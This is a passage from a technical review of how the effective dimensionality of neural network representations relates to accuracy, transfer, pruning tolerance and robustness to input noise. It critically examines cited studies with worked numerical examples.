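| Fixed | Encoder | 3.794 | 16.40% | 57.42% |

With the trainable classifier, the more collapsed projector was 2.9 points better than the encoder on the classes used in training but 24.5 points worse on the other data sets. On a data set of 102 kinds of flower, the projector's error was 64.5%, compared with 25.1% for the encoder.

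This is only indirect evidence about effective dimensionality. The projector comes later in the network, so it might be more specialised even without collapse. NC1 measures how tightly each class clusters, not how many directions the clusters occupy. The encoder with the fixed classifier was less collapsed than the one with the trainable classifier but transferred worse, so something besides collapse affects transfer.

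Collapse can help a network recognise that an image belongs to none of the classes it knows (out-of-distribution detection). With the fixed classifier, the average detection error was 69.5% for the projector and 90.6% for the encoder. This makes sense because an unfamiliar image is more likely to fall outside all the known classes if each forms a tight cluster. However, the encoder did better on the data set of pet pictures.

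*Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) studies networks that learn without labels and argues that they need to collapse only along directions relevant to the decision. It also cites earlier work in which measures of collapse on the new data set predicted how well a network would transfer. This is compatible with the harm from collapse described above, because clustering the images of each new class together helps with a new task unless the network has merged the new classes with one another because its old labels didn't distinguish them.

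How the remaining variation is spread also matters when there are few examples. Suppose two new classes have means 2 units apart, and a classifier estimates each mean from *n* examples and assigns new images to the nearer one. Within each class, a total variance *V* is spread evenly over *D* directions, all at right angles to the line between the means. If the classifier knew the exact means, this variation would be harmless. But errors in the estimated means tilt the boundary, and the variation then adds an error to each new image's score, with a variance of about

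2V² / (nD)

Without this error, the score is +2 for one class and −2 for the other. If *V* is 4 and *n* is 10, the error has a standard deviation of 1.8 when all the variation lies along one direction, but 0.18 when it is spread over 100 directions. For the same total variation within classes, higher dimensionality can therefore make new classes much easier to learn. This may help explain why networks with higher dimensionality tended to be better at learning new categories in Elmoznino and Bonner's study.

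### Accuracy in topographic networks

Topographic penalties usually lower accuracy on the task the network was trained for. Deb and colleagues compare their TopoNets with two earlier kinds of topographic network, measuring the drop from each network's own non-topographic baseline:

| Comparison | TopoNet | Earlier network |
|---|---|---|
| Topography in the same eight places as in TDANN, by Margalit and colleagues | 3% | 6% |
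| Strongest TopoLoss penalty, against LLCNN-G, by Qian and colleagues | 25% | 41% |

The comparison with TDANN controls only for where the topography was placed. TDANN learned without labels and TopoNet with them, so the two had different baselines and different tasks to preserve. Deb and colleagues' main text also leaves unclear whether the drops are percentage points or shares of the baseline. A 25% drop from 70% accuracy could mean 45% or 52.5%.

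Larger networks also lost accuracy. A ResNet-50 with the weaker of its two penalties performed about as well as an ordinary ResNet-18. Deb and colleagues rightly present this as a strong result for a topographic network, but it also means that the penalty cancelled the benefit of using a larger network.

Language models lost less accuracy than image networks. GPT-Neo models trained with TopoLoss matched their control, and NanoGPT models came close, on a test of whether a model prefers the grammatical version of two nearly identical sentences. The language models may have lost less simply because they were less constrained. The penalty applied to one layer per block in these models, but to every convolutional layer in the residual blocks of the image networks.

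In Truong and Hasson's small CIFAR-10 classifiers, accuracy was 78% in the control, between 77% and 78% with the activation-similarity penalty, and between 74% and 77% with the weight-similarity penalty. As the penalties grew stronger, the networks' confidence also became a less reliable guide to whether they were right. On MNIST, where the control reached about 97%, strong penalties lowered accuracy by up to about 2 percentage points.

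In the 2025 experiments, the weakest weight-similarity penalty slightly improved accuracy on MNIST. The weakest penalties also raised the participation ratio above the control's, so this improvement is not evidence that lower dimensionality helps.

### Are accuracy and dimensionality unrelated in TopoNets?

The drops in accuracy measure the effect of the penalties, but they don't show whether lower dimensionality caused it. Deb and colleagues found no significant relationship between performance and dimensionality, but their sample included only about ten ResNets and nine language models.

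With ten networks, a correlation must be beyond ±0.63 to be significant at the usual 5% level. With nine, the limit is ±0.67. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of ten networks would find no significant correlation about two times in three. An observed correlation of 0.4 would be compatible with true values from about −0.3 to 0.8. The null result is therefore consistent with either no relation or a fairly strong one.

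Deb and colleagues also report that dimensionality correlated significantly more strongly with smoothness than with performance. But the standard test for comparing correlations assumes independent samples, and both correlations come from the same networks.

Among the ResNet-18s, the strongest penalty greatly lowered accuracy. If dimensionality also fell as the penalty grew, then accuracy and dimensionality fell together in these networks, and including the more accurate ResNet-50s in the comparison could have hidden that relationship.

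The activation-similarity networks in *Beyond topography* kept their accuracy with a participation ratio of about 1. Most of this apparent compression came from the overall size of the activations, so the result is weak evidence of how few dimensions a classifier can use.

### Comparisons across many networks

Elmoznino and Bonner found that higher-dimensional networks better predicted how monkey and human visual cortex responds to new images. Deb and colleagues cite that paper for the opposite claim, that lower-dimensional models predict high-level visual cortex better. Predicting brain responses differs from classifying images because it requires a representation from which a simple readout can reproduce many different responses, including responses to features that are irrelevant to the labels.

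Yadav estimated the participation ratio of each layer in 52 published ImageNet classifiers, using 2,000 images. The classifiers came from 13 families and had accuracies from 58.1% to 85.8%. On ImageNet images, the last layer's participation ratio correlated with accuracy at +0.50, or +0.67 after adjusting for the number of parameters.

Yadav also computes what the paper calls total compression:

log(last layer's participation ratio / first layer's participation ratio)

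This had a correlation of −0.65 with accuracy, or −0.71 after the same adjustment. More accurate networks thus tended to have more dimensions in the last layer but also to lose a larger proportion of their first-layer dimensions.

Both can be true if the first layer's dimensionality rises faster with accuracy than the last layer's. Suppose dimensionality falls from 100 to 50 in a weaker network and from 500 to 100 in a stronger one. The stronger network ends with twice as many dimensions but keeps only a fifth of its original number, while the weaker one keeps half. Yadav does not report the correlation for the first layer alone, but the highest participation ratio in any layer had a correlation of +0.58 with accuracy, which is consistent with this explanation.

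The correlation with compression may therefore reflect the design of the first layer. An architecture that starts with more channels, or divides the image differently, can have a higher initial value for reasons unrelated to how well it compresses. Networks in the same family also share much of their design, so the 52 networks provide less evidence than 52 independent ones would.

Yadav reports similar correlations when measuring dimensionality on CIFAR-10 images and calls this a transfer evaluation. But the methods section doesn't describe training and scoring new classifiers on these images, so the result is weak evidence about transfer.

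### Why the correlation changes sign

In language models fine-tuned for classification, the relation is reversed, and lower dimensionality tends to go with higher accuracy. Across eight models trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2), the correlation between the last layer's participation ratio and accuracy was −0.96. It was −0.94 across four models trained on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

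The number of classes may explain the difference:

| Task | C − 1 | Most accurate network: participation ratio (accuracy) | Least accurate network: participation ratio (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 11 image networks | 9 | 4.2 (95.3%) | 1.9 (84.0%) |
| SST-2, 8 language models | 1 | 1.27 (95.3%) | 4.43 (83.5%) |
| MNLI, 4 language models | 2 | 1.89 (81.8%) | 5.21 (65.5%) |

In each case, the most accurate network has a participation ratio closer to C − 1 than the least accurate one does. A network below C − 1 could improve by separating its classes along more directions, and a network above it could improve by reducing the variation within classes. On ImageNet, where C − 1 is 999, the participation ratio of most networks probably has room to increase. If this is right, the participation ratio partly reflects how well the network has learned to separate the classes, and changing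 it directly would not necessarily improve accuracy.

But the same paper also includes a case where the network with lower dimensionality was more accurate. The ResNet-18 that Yadav used for the PCA test had a participation ratio of 9.8 and an accuracy of 86.8%. Another ResNet-18, also trained on CIFAR-10, had a participation ratio of 4.1 and an accuracy of 94.4%. Yadav does not explain the difference, which might come from the training or from how the two values were computed.

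Yadav's paper is a single-author preprint, and some of its claims go beyond its data. It calls all its correlations for the film-review models significant at the 1% level, including one of −0.60 across eight models, which would not be significant even at 5%. For 15 larger language models, it reports a correlation of 0.69 between compression and "representation quality", but it measures quality by the last layer's participation ratio, which is also part of the compression formula.

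### Changing the dimensionality of a trained network

Yadav also claims that dimensionality affects accuracy, based on an experiment that added noise to the last hidden layer of trained CIFAR-10 networks. In the ResNet-18, the strongest noise raised the participation ratio from 9.8 to about 229 and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. Across three networks and several noise levels, changes in dimensionality correlated with changes in accuracy at −0.94.

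The extra dimensions may not have caused the loss in accuracy. Noise raises the participation ratio, but it also corrupts the activations that the classifier uses, and that corruption alone could explain the errors. Noise confined to directions that the classifier does not use would raise the dimensionality without changing any predictions. The ResNet-18 lost little accuracy, which suggests that much of the noise fell in such directions.

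The correlation also depends heavily on DenseNet-121, which lost 75.7 points, while the two ResNets lost 1.5 and 1.7. Yadav attributes the larger loss to DenseNet's many skip connections, through which small disturbances can spread. That seems unlikely, because the noise entered after those connections. A simpler explanation is that the same amount of noise was much larger relative to DenseNet's activations.

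Higher dimensionality went with lower accuracy in the noise experiment but with higher accuracy in the comparison of 52 networks. These results would contradict each other if dimensionality itself determined accuracy.

The PCA test is more informative, because it removes directions without adding noise. It shows that a trained CIFAR-10 classifier barely uses the directions beyond the ninth. Accuracy stayed the same when they were removed, so the test gives no reason to lower dimensionality to improve accuracy. It also doesn't show whether the removed directions would have helped with a new task.

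### Fewer dimensions in expert game players

Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) to train networks to play the video game Pong, in which scores range from −21 to +21. The participation ratios below come from the 64-unit output of the second of two fully connected layers.

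Of nine networks with every layer trainable, the four experts scored at least 18 and had participation ratios between 9.3 and 12.6. The other five got stuck at scores below 15 and had participation ratios between 17.7 and 29.1. At the end of a separate series of measurements, one of the stuck networks had a participation ratio of 31.3, compared with about 11 for a typical expert.

The gap is striking, but Norton rightly calls it suggestive, because a single network between the two groups would blur the division. The comparison also mixes networks at different stages of training, since two of the four experts were measured very early, when only 36 units in the first fully connected layer were active.

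More dimensions can also accompany better play. Between 1 million and 100 million training steps, one stuck network's participation ratio rose from 4.3 to 31.3 while its score improved from −18.4 to +14.8. In three other networks, Norton froze the convolutional layers at their random starting weights and trained only the later layers. The network with the lowest participation ratio, 9.6, scored 14.1, while the other two, with ratios of 11.7 and 13.7, scored 18.4 and 18.7.

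Another problem is that each network was measured on frames from its own games. An expert may keep the ball moving in a few regular patterns while a weaker player meets a wider range of situations, so even two identical layers could have different participation ratios. In Norton's results for another game, Breakout, the same trained network had a participation ratio of 3.6 when the game randomly repeated some of the network's moves and 8.9 when it did not. Measuring all the Pong networks on the same recorded frames would show whether the representations themselves differ.

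### Which results conflict

Norton and Yadav both use the participation ratio near the output, but their apparently opposite results may reflect different tasks and inputs. A network could need far more dimensions to choose among ImageNet's thousand classes than among Pong's few moves.

Yadav's result also appears to conflict with that of Brown and colleagues, whose most accurate classifiers had a low dimension in the last hidden layer. Both results concern the end of the network, but Brown and colleagues used TwoNN and varied the regularisation within one architecture, while Yadav used a linear measure and compared many architectures. The two measures can differ because a last layer can spread its classes over many linear directions while the images within each class lie on a surface with few dimensions. In both studies, the more accurate networks tended to have a higher peak dimension in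 the earlier layers.

The two ResNet-18 results in Yadav's paper are harder to reconcile, because they use the same architecture, data set and formula. Publishing the eigenspectra of both networks would show whether the more accurate one used fewer directions to separate its classes or spread its variance less evenly over the same nine directions.

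## Pruning and the removal of units

Yadav's PCA test removed hundreds of directions from a layer with almost no loss of accuracy. Pruning removes weights or whole units, and being able to remove most of a layer's directions doesn't mean that most of its units can be removed too. Networks with lower-dimensional activations only sometimes tolerate more pruning, and the most favourable results come from networks that training had already prepared for the kind of removal tested.

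### The argument from redundancy

The argument that low dimensionality protects a network against pruning runs as follows:

1. If a layer has few effective dimensions, its units are nearly linear combinations of one another.
2. A unit that is a linear combination of others is redundant, so removing it does no harm.
3. A network with few effective dimensions therefore survives pruning.

The opening premise is not always true. The two 120-unit layers described earlier both have a participation ratio of 5, but the premise holds only for the one made of groups of identical units. In the other, every pair of units has a correlation of 0.44, and the best linear combination of the other 119 units predicts only 43% of a unit's variance.

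The premise about redundant units has a different problem, because the next layer's weights may not be set to use the information that remains after a unit is removed. This is true even if the unit is a linear combination of others, which still carry its information.

The two 100-unit layers described earlier both have a participation ratio of 1, but removing units affects them differently. In the concentrated layer, one unit carries the whole signal, so removing that unit destroys it. In the shared layer, all 100 units are identical and each supplies a hundredth of what the next layer receives, so removing any ten weakens the signal by a tenth.

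If an experimenter removes units at random, the shared and concentrated layers keep the same amount of signal on average: 90% after ten removals and 40% after sixty. But in any one trial, the concentrated layer keeps either all of its signal or none. If the next layer needs at least half the signal, the shared layer works in every trial up to fifty removals and in none after that. The concentrated layer fails in 10% of trials after ten removals but still works in 40% after sixty. Sharing a signal across units therefore makes failure less likely when few units are removed, but can make it more likely when many are.

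The order of removal also matters. An experimenter who removes the least variable units first can remove 99 units from the concentrated layer without any loss. The participation ratio reflects none of this because it does not depend on the axes.

One of the two ways to close the gap is to readjust the remaining weights. After ten removals from the shared layer, multiplying the other ninety outgoing weights by 100/90 restores the full signal. More generally, if the activation of unit *k* always equals Σ cⱼhⱼ, where the hⱼ are the activations of the remaining units, then adding wₖcⱼ to the outgoing weight of each remaining unit *j* leaves the output unchanged. Here wₖ is the outgoing weight of unit *k*. If the remaining units predict only part of unit *k*'s variance, the rest remains as error. In the layer with correlations of 0.44, readjustment after losing one unit removes only 43% of the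 error variance.

The other way is to rotate the axes before removing any of them. A rotation can turn the shared layer into the concentrated one, and the 99 axes without signal are then safe to remove. Neither method helps once the concentrated layer has lost its only active unit.

### Prunable units and redundant units

In *Frivolous Units* (2021), Casper, Boix and colleagues study this difference in single units. They call a unit prunable if removing it hardly changes the network's output, and redundant if its activation is a linear combination of other units' activations in the same layer. Both types are "frivolous" because a narrower network could compute the same function without them.

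To prove that the two properties are distinct, they start with a narrow network whose last hidden layer has activations *u* and output weights θ, and construct layers twice as wide that give exactly the same output. In the table, *v* stands for additional activations that are uncorrelated with *u* and with one another, and *b* is a large constant. The last column follows from the formula for the participation ratio.

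| Extra units are | Activations | Output weights | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prunable and redundant | u, u | θ, 0 | Unchanged |
| Only prunable | u, v | θ, 0 | Can double |
| Only redundant | u, u | (θ + b)/2, (θ − b)/2 | Unchanged |

The last row is a counterexample to the premise that redundant units are safe to remove. If θ is 1 and *b* is 100, two identical units have output weights of 50.5 and −49.5. Together they contribute the correct value, 1 × *u*. Removing the unit with the negative weight would leave 50.5 × *u*, making the output badly wrong. Resetting the remaining unit's weight to 1 would correct it.

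The middle row counts against the opposite claim, that high dimensionality makes a network fragile. The new units add dimensions, but the output does not depend on them. If an experimenter removes a fixed number of units at random, the wide layer therefore loses fewer useful ones on average than the narrow layer.

Casper and colleagues then measured prunability and redundancy in trained networks with widths from a quarter to four times the standard. To measure prunability, they removed random units until 20% of the predicted labels changed. They calculated redundancy from the eigenspectrum, as the number of units minus the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance.

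Their most informative comparison uses AlexNets (an early type of convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10 without explicit regularisation. These networks differed only in width and in the method for choosing the random starting weights. With the Glorot method, which gives smaller starting weights, wider networks were more resistant to losing a given share of their units, although correlations between units rose only slightly. With the He method, which gives larger starting weights, wider networks developed much stronger correlations, but their resistance improved much less.

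This is nearly the opposite of what the redundancy argument predicts. The correlations come only from the last convolutional layer, so other layers might behave differently. But the comparison is hard to explain if correlated units are what protect a network.

In ImageNet classifiers, doubling the width multiplied the number of prunable units by 3.2 to 3.9, but the number of redundant units by only 1.8 to 2.2. Some of this difference may come from the counting method. In convolutional layers, Casper and colleagues counted each position in a channel as a separate unit when measuring prunability, but counted the whole channel as one unit when measuring redundancy.

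Data augmentation, dropout and weight decay had only modest effects on how the number of each type of unit grew with width. Both numbers also grew in networks that had memorised randomly labelled images, so having many of these units is not a sign that a network will work well on new data.

### Dropout and lesions

Prince, Fajardo and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Dropout Reveals an Optimal Balance of Efficiency and Robustness*, measured dimensionality and resistance to lesions in the same networks. They trained ten AlexNets on ImageNet without weight decay, with dropout probabilities from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. They applied dropout to fc6 and fc7, two fully connected layers near the output.

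To measure dimensionality, they recorded the activations of fc6 for 1,000 images with dropout switched off, standardised each unit, and fitted a power law to the first 250 eigenvalues. The exponent rose systematically with the dropout probability, so dimensionality fell. Accuracy varied much less, with all ten networks within 10% of one another on top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the network's five best guesses). The most accurate network had a dropout probability of 0.5.

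The lesions set the outputs of randomly chosen fc6 units to zero. Prince and colleagues varied the share of units removed from 0 to 95%, repeated each lesion with ten random sets of units, and reported accuracy as a percentage of the network's accuracy before the lesion. More dropout during training made networks more resistant to lesions, up to a dropout probability of about 0.7. Networks trained with even more dropout had still fewer effective dimensions but were brittle under large lesions.

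In fc7, by contrast, resistance kept increasing with dropout and didn't fall at the highest values. Prince and colleagues conclude that the slope of the eigenspectrum and robustness to lesions do not necessarily go together in every layer.

Even where lower dimensionality and robustness occur together, the first may not cause the second. Dropout removes random units during training, and the lesions remove random units afterwards. A network trained with a dropout probability of 0.7 has learned to classify images with about 70% of these units missing, so it should tolerate large lesions whatever its eigenspectrum. A useful control would be a network that reaches the same exponent by another method, such as weight decay. Prince and colleagues suggest trying weight penalties, and leave open whether these would have different effects on representations and robustness.

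The decline above 0.7 in fc6 needs a separate explanation. Dropout usually scales up the surviving activations during training, but Prince and colleagues do not mention doing this for the lesions. Without rescaling, an 80% lesion would leave the next layer with about a fifth of its usual input and weaken the signal everywhere, as in the shared layer above.

This could also explain why fc7 behaved differently. Only the final classifier follows fc7, and weakening all of the classifier's inputs equally changes the ranking of the labels very little. Lesions in fc6 weaken the input to another layer of ReLU units, but that layer's constant terms stay at full size, which can switch units on or off. This explanation is speculative, but repeating the lesions with rescaled activations would be an easy test.

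The location of the peak is also uncertain, because Prince and colleagues trained only one network at each dropout probability. Their error bars show variation between sets of removed units, not between training runs.

### Topographic networks

Deb and colleagues tested their TopoNets with magnitude pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero. In ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and GPT-Neo-125M, networks trained with TopoLoss, a penalty that favours smooth maps of weights, lost less performance than the controls when the same share of weights was pruned. The score was the change in performance, so it may overstate the robustness of the ResNet-18 with the strongest penalty, which had already lost a lot of accuracy before pruning.

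Deb and colleagues take the result as evidence that TopoNets have sparser weights, meaning that more of the weights are close to zero. They do not attribute it to lower dimensionality. They distinguish weight sparseness and parameter efficiency, which concern the resources a model uses, from effective dimensionality, which concerns the complexity of its features.

The number of weights that can be pruned from a matrix does not determine how many dimensions of its input it passes on. The identity matrix for 100 units has 10,000 entries, of which 9,900 are zero, so magnitude pruning can remove 99% of its weights with no effect. Yet the matrix passes on all 100 dimensions of its input. A matrix whose entries are all equal and nonzero passes on only one dimension, but it has no small weights to prune.

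It is less clear why TopoLoss makes weights sparse. A smooth patch of large weights satisfies the penalty just as well as a smooth patch of small ones. The sparseness must therefore come from how the penalty interacts with the task, or from some other feature of training.

Deb and colleagues also reduced the number of parameters directly, by downsampling. They laid out a layer's weights on the grid and shrank the grid, as one shrinks a photograph. Shrinking the topographic layers of GPT-Neo-125M by 80% cut the whole model's parameter count by 19%, from 125.6 million to 102.3 million. The smaller models still performed well, especially those with strong topography.

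This test closely resembles the training objective. The blurring step in TopoLoss keeps one ninth of the values, and downsampling by 80% keeps one fifth. TopoLoss therefore trained the models for a more severe version of the same compression.

Downsampling reduced the performance of convolutional networks to zero, which Deb and colleagues attribute to a limitation of the architecture. The convolutional TopoNets with smoother maps also had fewer effective dimensions, so low dimensionality was not enough to make downsampling work.

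Poli, Dupoux and Riad report that their global topographic penalty also made convolutional networks more resistant to pruning. It is unclear from this result whether the dimensionality, the distribution of weight sizes or something else was responsible.

### What readjusting the weights recovers

In *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a network's redundancy can be found by pruning. They trained "student" networks with 3 to 20 hidden units to reproduce the outputs of a small "teacher" network with ten hidden ReLU units. A student with more than ten hidden units has more units than the task requires.

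To estimate how much of each student was necessary, they used a quantity called the behavioural recovery rank:

1. Find the directions in the space of weights along which a small change alters the network's outputs most. These are the leading eigenvectors of a Hessian.
2. Starting from zero, rebuild the trained weights using only the first *k* of these directions.
3. Find the smallest *k* for which the rebuilt network's error is below a chosen limit.

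Each additional hidden unit adds 21 parameters. Until the student was as wide as the teacher, each added unit raised the recovery rank by 10.8 on average. Beyond that width, each unit raised it by only 1.7, so most of the extra parameters were unnecessary for reaching the chosen accuracy.

Pruning did not reveal this redundancy. Matveev and colleagues tried three methods without retraining: removing the smallest weights, removing whole units in the order that did least harm, and removing the weights with the smallest estimated effect on the output. With all three, the number of parameters they had to keep kept growing as the network became wider than the teacher.

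This can happen when a wide student uses two identical units where the teacher has one, each supplying half of the output. One of them is redundant, but removing either halves the contribution. In a further experiment, Matveev and colleagues recalculated the output weights by least squares after each removal. The number of parameters kept then no longer grew with the student's width for the method that removes whole units, but it still grew for the two methods that remove individual weights.

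Pruning could therefore remove much of the redundancy once the remaining weights were allowed to adjust. This adjustment is substantial, since the output layer contains about half of the weights in these small networks.

The recovery rank counts directions in the space of weights, so the experiment does not test whether students with lower-dimensional activations tolerate more pruning. The levelling-off also depends on the task and the required accuracy. It disappeared when Matveev and colleagues set a much stricter error limit, and in classifiers trained on MNIST, the rank kept growing as the hidden layers widened from 32 to 160 units.

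### Compressing features to a few directions

Sanyal and colleagues tested compression in a way that combines rotation with readjustment. They took the activations of a trained network, used PCA to keep only a few directions, and trained a new linear classifier on the result. They compared networks trained with their low-rank penalty with controls:

| Representation | Directions kept | Accuracy with penalty | Accuracy of control |
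|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, last hidden layer | 2,048 (all) | 78.1% | 75.6% |
| | 10 | 76.5% | 68.4% |
| | 5 | 72% | 48% |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, before the last block | 16,384 (all) | 91.1% | 90.7% |
| | 20 | 88.5% | 76.9% |
| | 10 | 75% | 61.7% |

When only five directions were kept, the penalised ResNet-50 lost about 6 points of accuracy and the control lost nearly 28. The small difference in accuracy before compression cannot explain a gap this large. This result is the clearest case in which a regulariser that lowers dimensionality also makes a network tolerate more removal.

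But the penalty trains the network to have little variance outside a small subspace, and the test removes directions with low variance, so training and testing are closely matched, as they are with dropout and lesions. The rotation and the new classifier also help the compressed network, so the result doesn't show how well the original network would perform after losing randomly chosen units.

Sanyal and colleagues also replaced the last block and final layer of the ResNet-18, which have 8.4 million parameters, with a linear classifier about a fiftieth of the size. They put the loss in accuracy at less than 1%, but the linear classifier reached 91.1% with the penalised network, 3.4 points below the 94.5% they report elsewhere for the full penalised network. The control lost 3.9 points, from 94.6% to 90.7%. The penalty therefore made little difference to this form of compression, in which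 the classifier still received all 16,384 activations.

### Rotating a language model before cutting it

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, apply rotation to large language models. A transformer consists of blocks that each read a vector of activations and add their output to it. Between blocks, many transformers use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its length. Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so for any rotation matrix *Q*

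RMSNorm(XQ)Qᵀ = RMSNorm(X)

where each row of *X* is one vector. The method works as follows:

1. Run sample text through the model and use PCA to find the principal components of the vectors between blocks.
2. Rotate the axes so that they line up with these components, in descending order.
3. Merge the rotations into the weight matrices at the start and end of each block. The model still gives exactly the same output.
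4. Delete the last axes, by deleting the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices.

Some models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of each vector. Ashkboos and colleagues move the subtraction into the neighbouring weights, which turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm without changing the model's output.

Llama 2 70B and OPT 66B kept 99% of their performance on zero-shot tasks with up to 25% of their parameters removed, and Phi-2 kept 90%. The remaining matrices are smaller but otherwise ordinary, so the models run faster without special software. Running Llama 2 70B on consumer graphics cards took 64% of the original total computation.

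The same trick doesn't work directly on the hidden units inside a block, because their nonlinearity acts on each unit separately. For example, a ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) clockwise by 45° first gives (0, −1.41). The ReLU turns this into (0, 0), and no rotation can recover the 1. *IntraSlice* (2026), which uses PCA within blocks, lists such nonlinear constraints among its remaining difficulties.

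Other successors change how or when the rotation is chosen. According to *RCPU* (2025), RotPruner learns a rotation for each layer that makes the layer easier to prune, while DenoiseRotator trains rotations to concentrate the importance scores that guide pruning. RCPU first removes columns of weights, then computes a rotation that reduces the resulting error. *Change-of-Basis Pruning via Rotational Invariance* (2025) presents another method in this family.

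### Which eigenspectra tolerate slicing

Rotation removes the dependence on the original axes, but the participation ratio still doesn't determine how many directions one can remove. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) shows that SliceGPT minimises the average squared error in the activations. This error is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of UᵀCU, where the columns of *U* are the removed directions and *C* is the uncentred covariance matrix. Removing the directions with the smallest eigenvalues minimises the error, which then equals the sum of those eigenvalues.

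The variance lost by removing the smallest directions therefore depends on the tail of the spectrum, whereas the participation ratio depends mostly on the largest eigenvalues. Of the two spectra compared earlier, one has an eigenvalue of 100 and ninety-nine of 1 (participation ratio 3.9), and the other has ten equal nonzero eigenvalues (participation ratio 10). Suppose both layers have 100 units and average activations of zero, so that centring makes no difference. Removing the 25 smallest directions removes 25/199, or about 13%, of the variance in the layer with the lower participation ratio, while the other layer loses none.

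The two layers need 81 and 9 components to capture 90% of the variance, and this count ranks them correctly. A regulariser could thus lower the participation ratio by enlarging one direction without making the layer easier to slice.

Even the tail of the spectrum gives only the error in the activations, not in the output, because a direction with little variance can have large outgoing weights. *IrekoGPT* (2026) points out that SliceGPT cuts each layer before moving to the next, so the principal components of later layers reflect the earlier cuts. The eigenspectra of the intact model therefore become a less reliable guide as the cuts get deeper.

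The different results for Phi-2 and the two larger models don't show whether lower-dimensional language models tolerate more slicing, because the models also differ in size and training data. A better test would be to slice GPT-Neo models trained with and without TopoLoss, which have the same architecture and similar performance, and compare their losses with the tails of their eigenspectra.

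## Random noise in the input

Redundancy can protect a network when pruning removes units, but it does not help when random noise corrupts the input image. Two units with identical incoming weights receive the same noisy image and make the same error, so averaging them cancels none of it. Any argument that low dimensionality protects against this noise therefore has to rely on projection.

### What a projection would remove

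PCA denoising removes the noise outside the subspace that contains the signal. Suppose the clean activations in the 512-unit last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 lie in a ten-dimensional subspace, and the noise reaching that layer has the same variance in every direction. Projecting onto the subspace would then keep 10/512, or about 2%, of the noise's expected squared length.

Removing this much noise may help the classifier only a little. To decide between two classes, the final layer compares two weighted sums of the activations. If *u* is the difference between the two lists of weights, the noise shifts the comparison by a random amount with variance σ²|u|². Noise at right angles to *u* doesn't affect the comparison, so removing it doesn't help. If *u* lies in the ten-direction subspace, the projection removes 98% of the noise energy without changing the decision. If half of *u*'s squared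 length lies outside the subspace, the projection halves the variance of the shift.

Training tends to put *u* inside the subspace. Each gradient step changes the final layer's weights by a combination of activations, so the change lies in the subspace that the activations span. Weight decay shrinks any part of the random starting weights that lies outside it. This fits with a remark by Sanyal and colleagues that projecting a trained network's activations to a lower rank did not make it robust. A penalty applied during training could still help, because it can also change how earlier layers respond to noise.

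### Directions absent from the clean data

Experimenters usually measure dimensionality on clean inputs, which say nothing about how the network responds to directions in which those inputs never vary. A layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show the problem:

f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, c·x₂)

Suppose x₂ is 0 in every clean input. Handwritten digits in MNIST have inputs like this, because the corner pixels are always black. The clean outputs vary only along the first axis, so the participation ratio is 1 for every value of *c*. If noise of variance σ² then reaches both inputs, the expected squared change in the output is σ²(1 + c²), which grows with *c*. With σ = 0.1 and a variance of 1 in x₁, the values are:

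| *c* | Participation ratio, clean inputs | Expected squared change from noise | Participation ratio, noisy inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.01 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 1 | 100.01 | 1.02 |

Measuring the participation ratio on noisy inputs doesn't solve the problem. The ratio rises at first, but at *c* = 100 the noise dominates the outputs. Because the noise lies along one direction, the ratio falls back to almost 1.

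The effect of small random noise on a network's output depends on the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. For small noise of variance σ² in each input, the expected squared change in the output is approximately σ² times the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian. *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks* (2022) penalises the Jacobian's largest singular value, which is the most that the network stretches a small change in any direction. The penalty has no term for dimensionality, but the paper reports better generalisation than earlier spectral penalties gave and strong protection against natural and adversarial noise.

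Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove a similar result for networks with two linear layers, which compute W₂W₁x. Among networks that fit the training data as well as possible, the expected loss under input noise is

(σ²/2) × (sum of the squared entries of W₂W₁) + a constant

The hidden representation does not appear in this formula. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix *Q*, changes the hidden activations but leaves the product W₂W₁ unchanged. A suitable *Q* can raise or lower the participation ratio without affecting robustness to input noise. Braun and colleagues show that even the networks with the lowest possible loss under noise can have almost any hidden representation that preserves the information needed for the task.

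They also tested nonlinear networks. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 ReLU units on MNIST, from eight random starting points, and modified each in four ways:

- Scaling changed a unit's incoming and outgoing weights in opposite proportions, as in the earlier ReLU example.
- Duplication copied units and halved the outgoing weights of both the original and the copy.
- Nuisance units had arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero.
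- An input-null change altered the incoming weights only in directions in which the training images never vary.

Under input noise, only the input-null change increased the test error. The other three changes could not affect it, because they leave the network's output the same for every possible image, noisy or clean. Yet scaling can change the participation ratio, and nuisance units can add any number of dimensions. The input-null change leaves every activation on the training images unchanged, so it does not affect any measure of dimensionality computed on those images. But it makes the trained network more sensitive to noise, as in the two-input example.

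### Directions that the clean data do use

The argument for low dimensionality is stronger when the noise moves an input along directions in which clean inputs already vary. For example, the earlier layer of 100 units that computes cos kθ and sin kθ for *k* from 1 to 50 has a participation ratio of 100, although its input is a single angle. A small error δ in the angle moves the activations by a squared distance of about 42,925δ². The squared length of the activation vector is 50, so the squared relative change is about 860δ². A layer with only cos θ and sin θ would have a participation ratio of 2 and a squared relative change of δ².

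The layer needs units that oscillate quickly to spread one angle over so many dimensions, and these units are sensitive to small errors. Stringer and colleagues' argument about smooth codes depends on the same idea. But low dimensionality does not guarantee low sensitivity. A layer with only cos 50θ and sin 50θ also has a participation ratio of 2, but its relative change is 2,500δ², which is larger than the 100-unit layer's.

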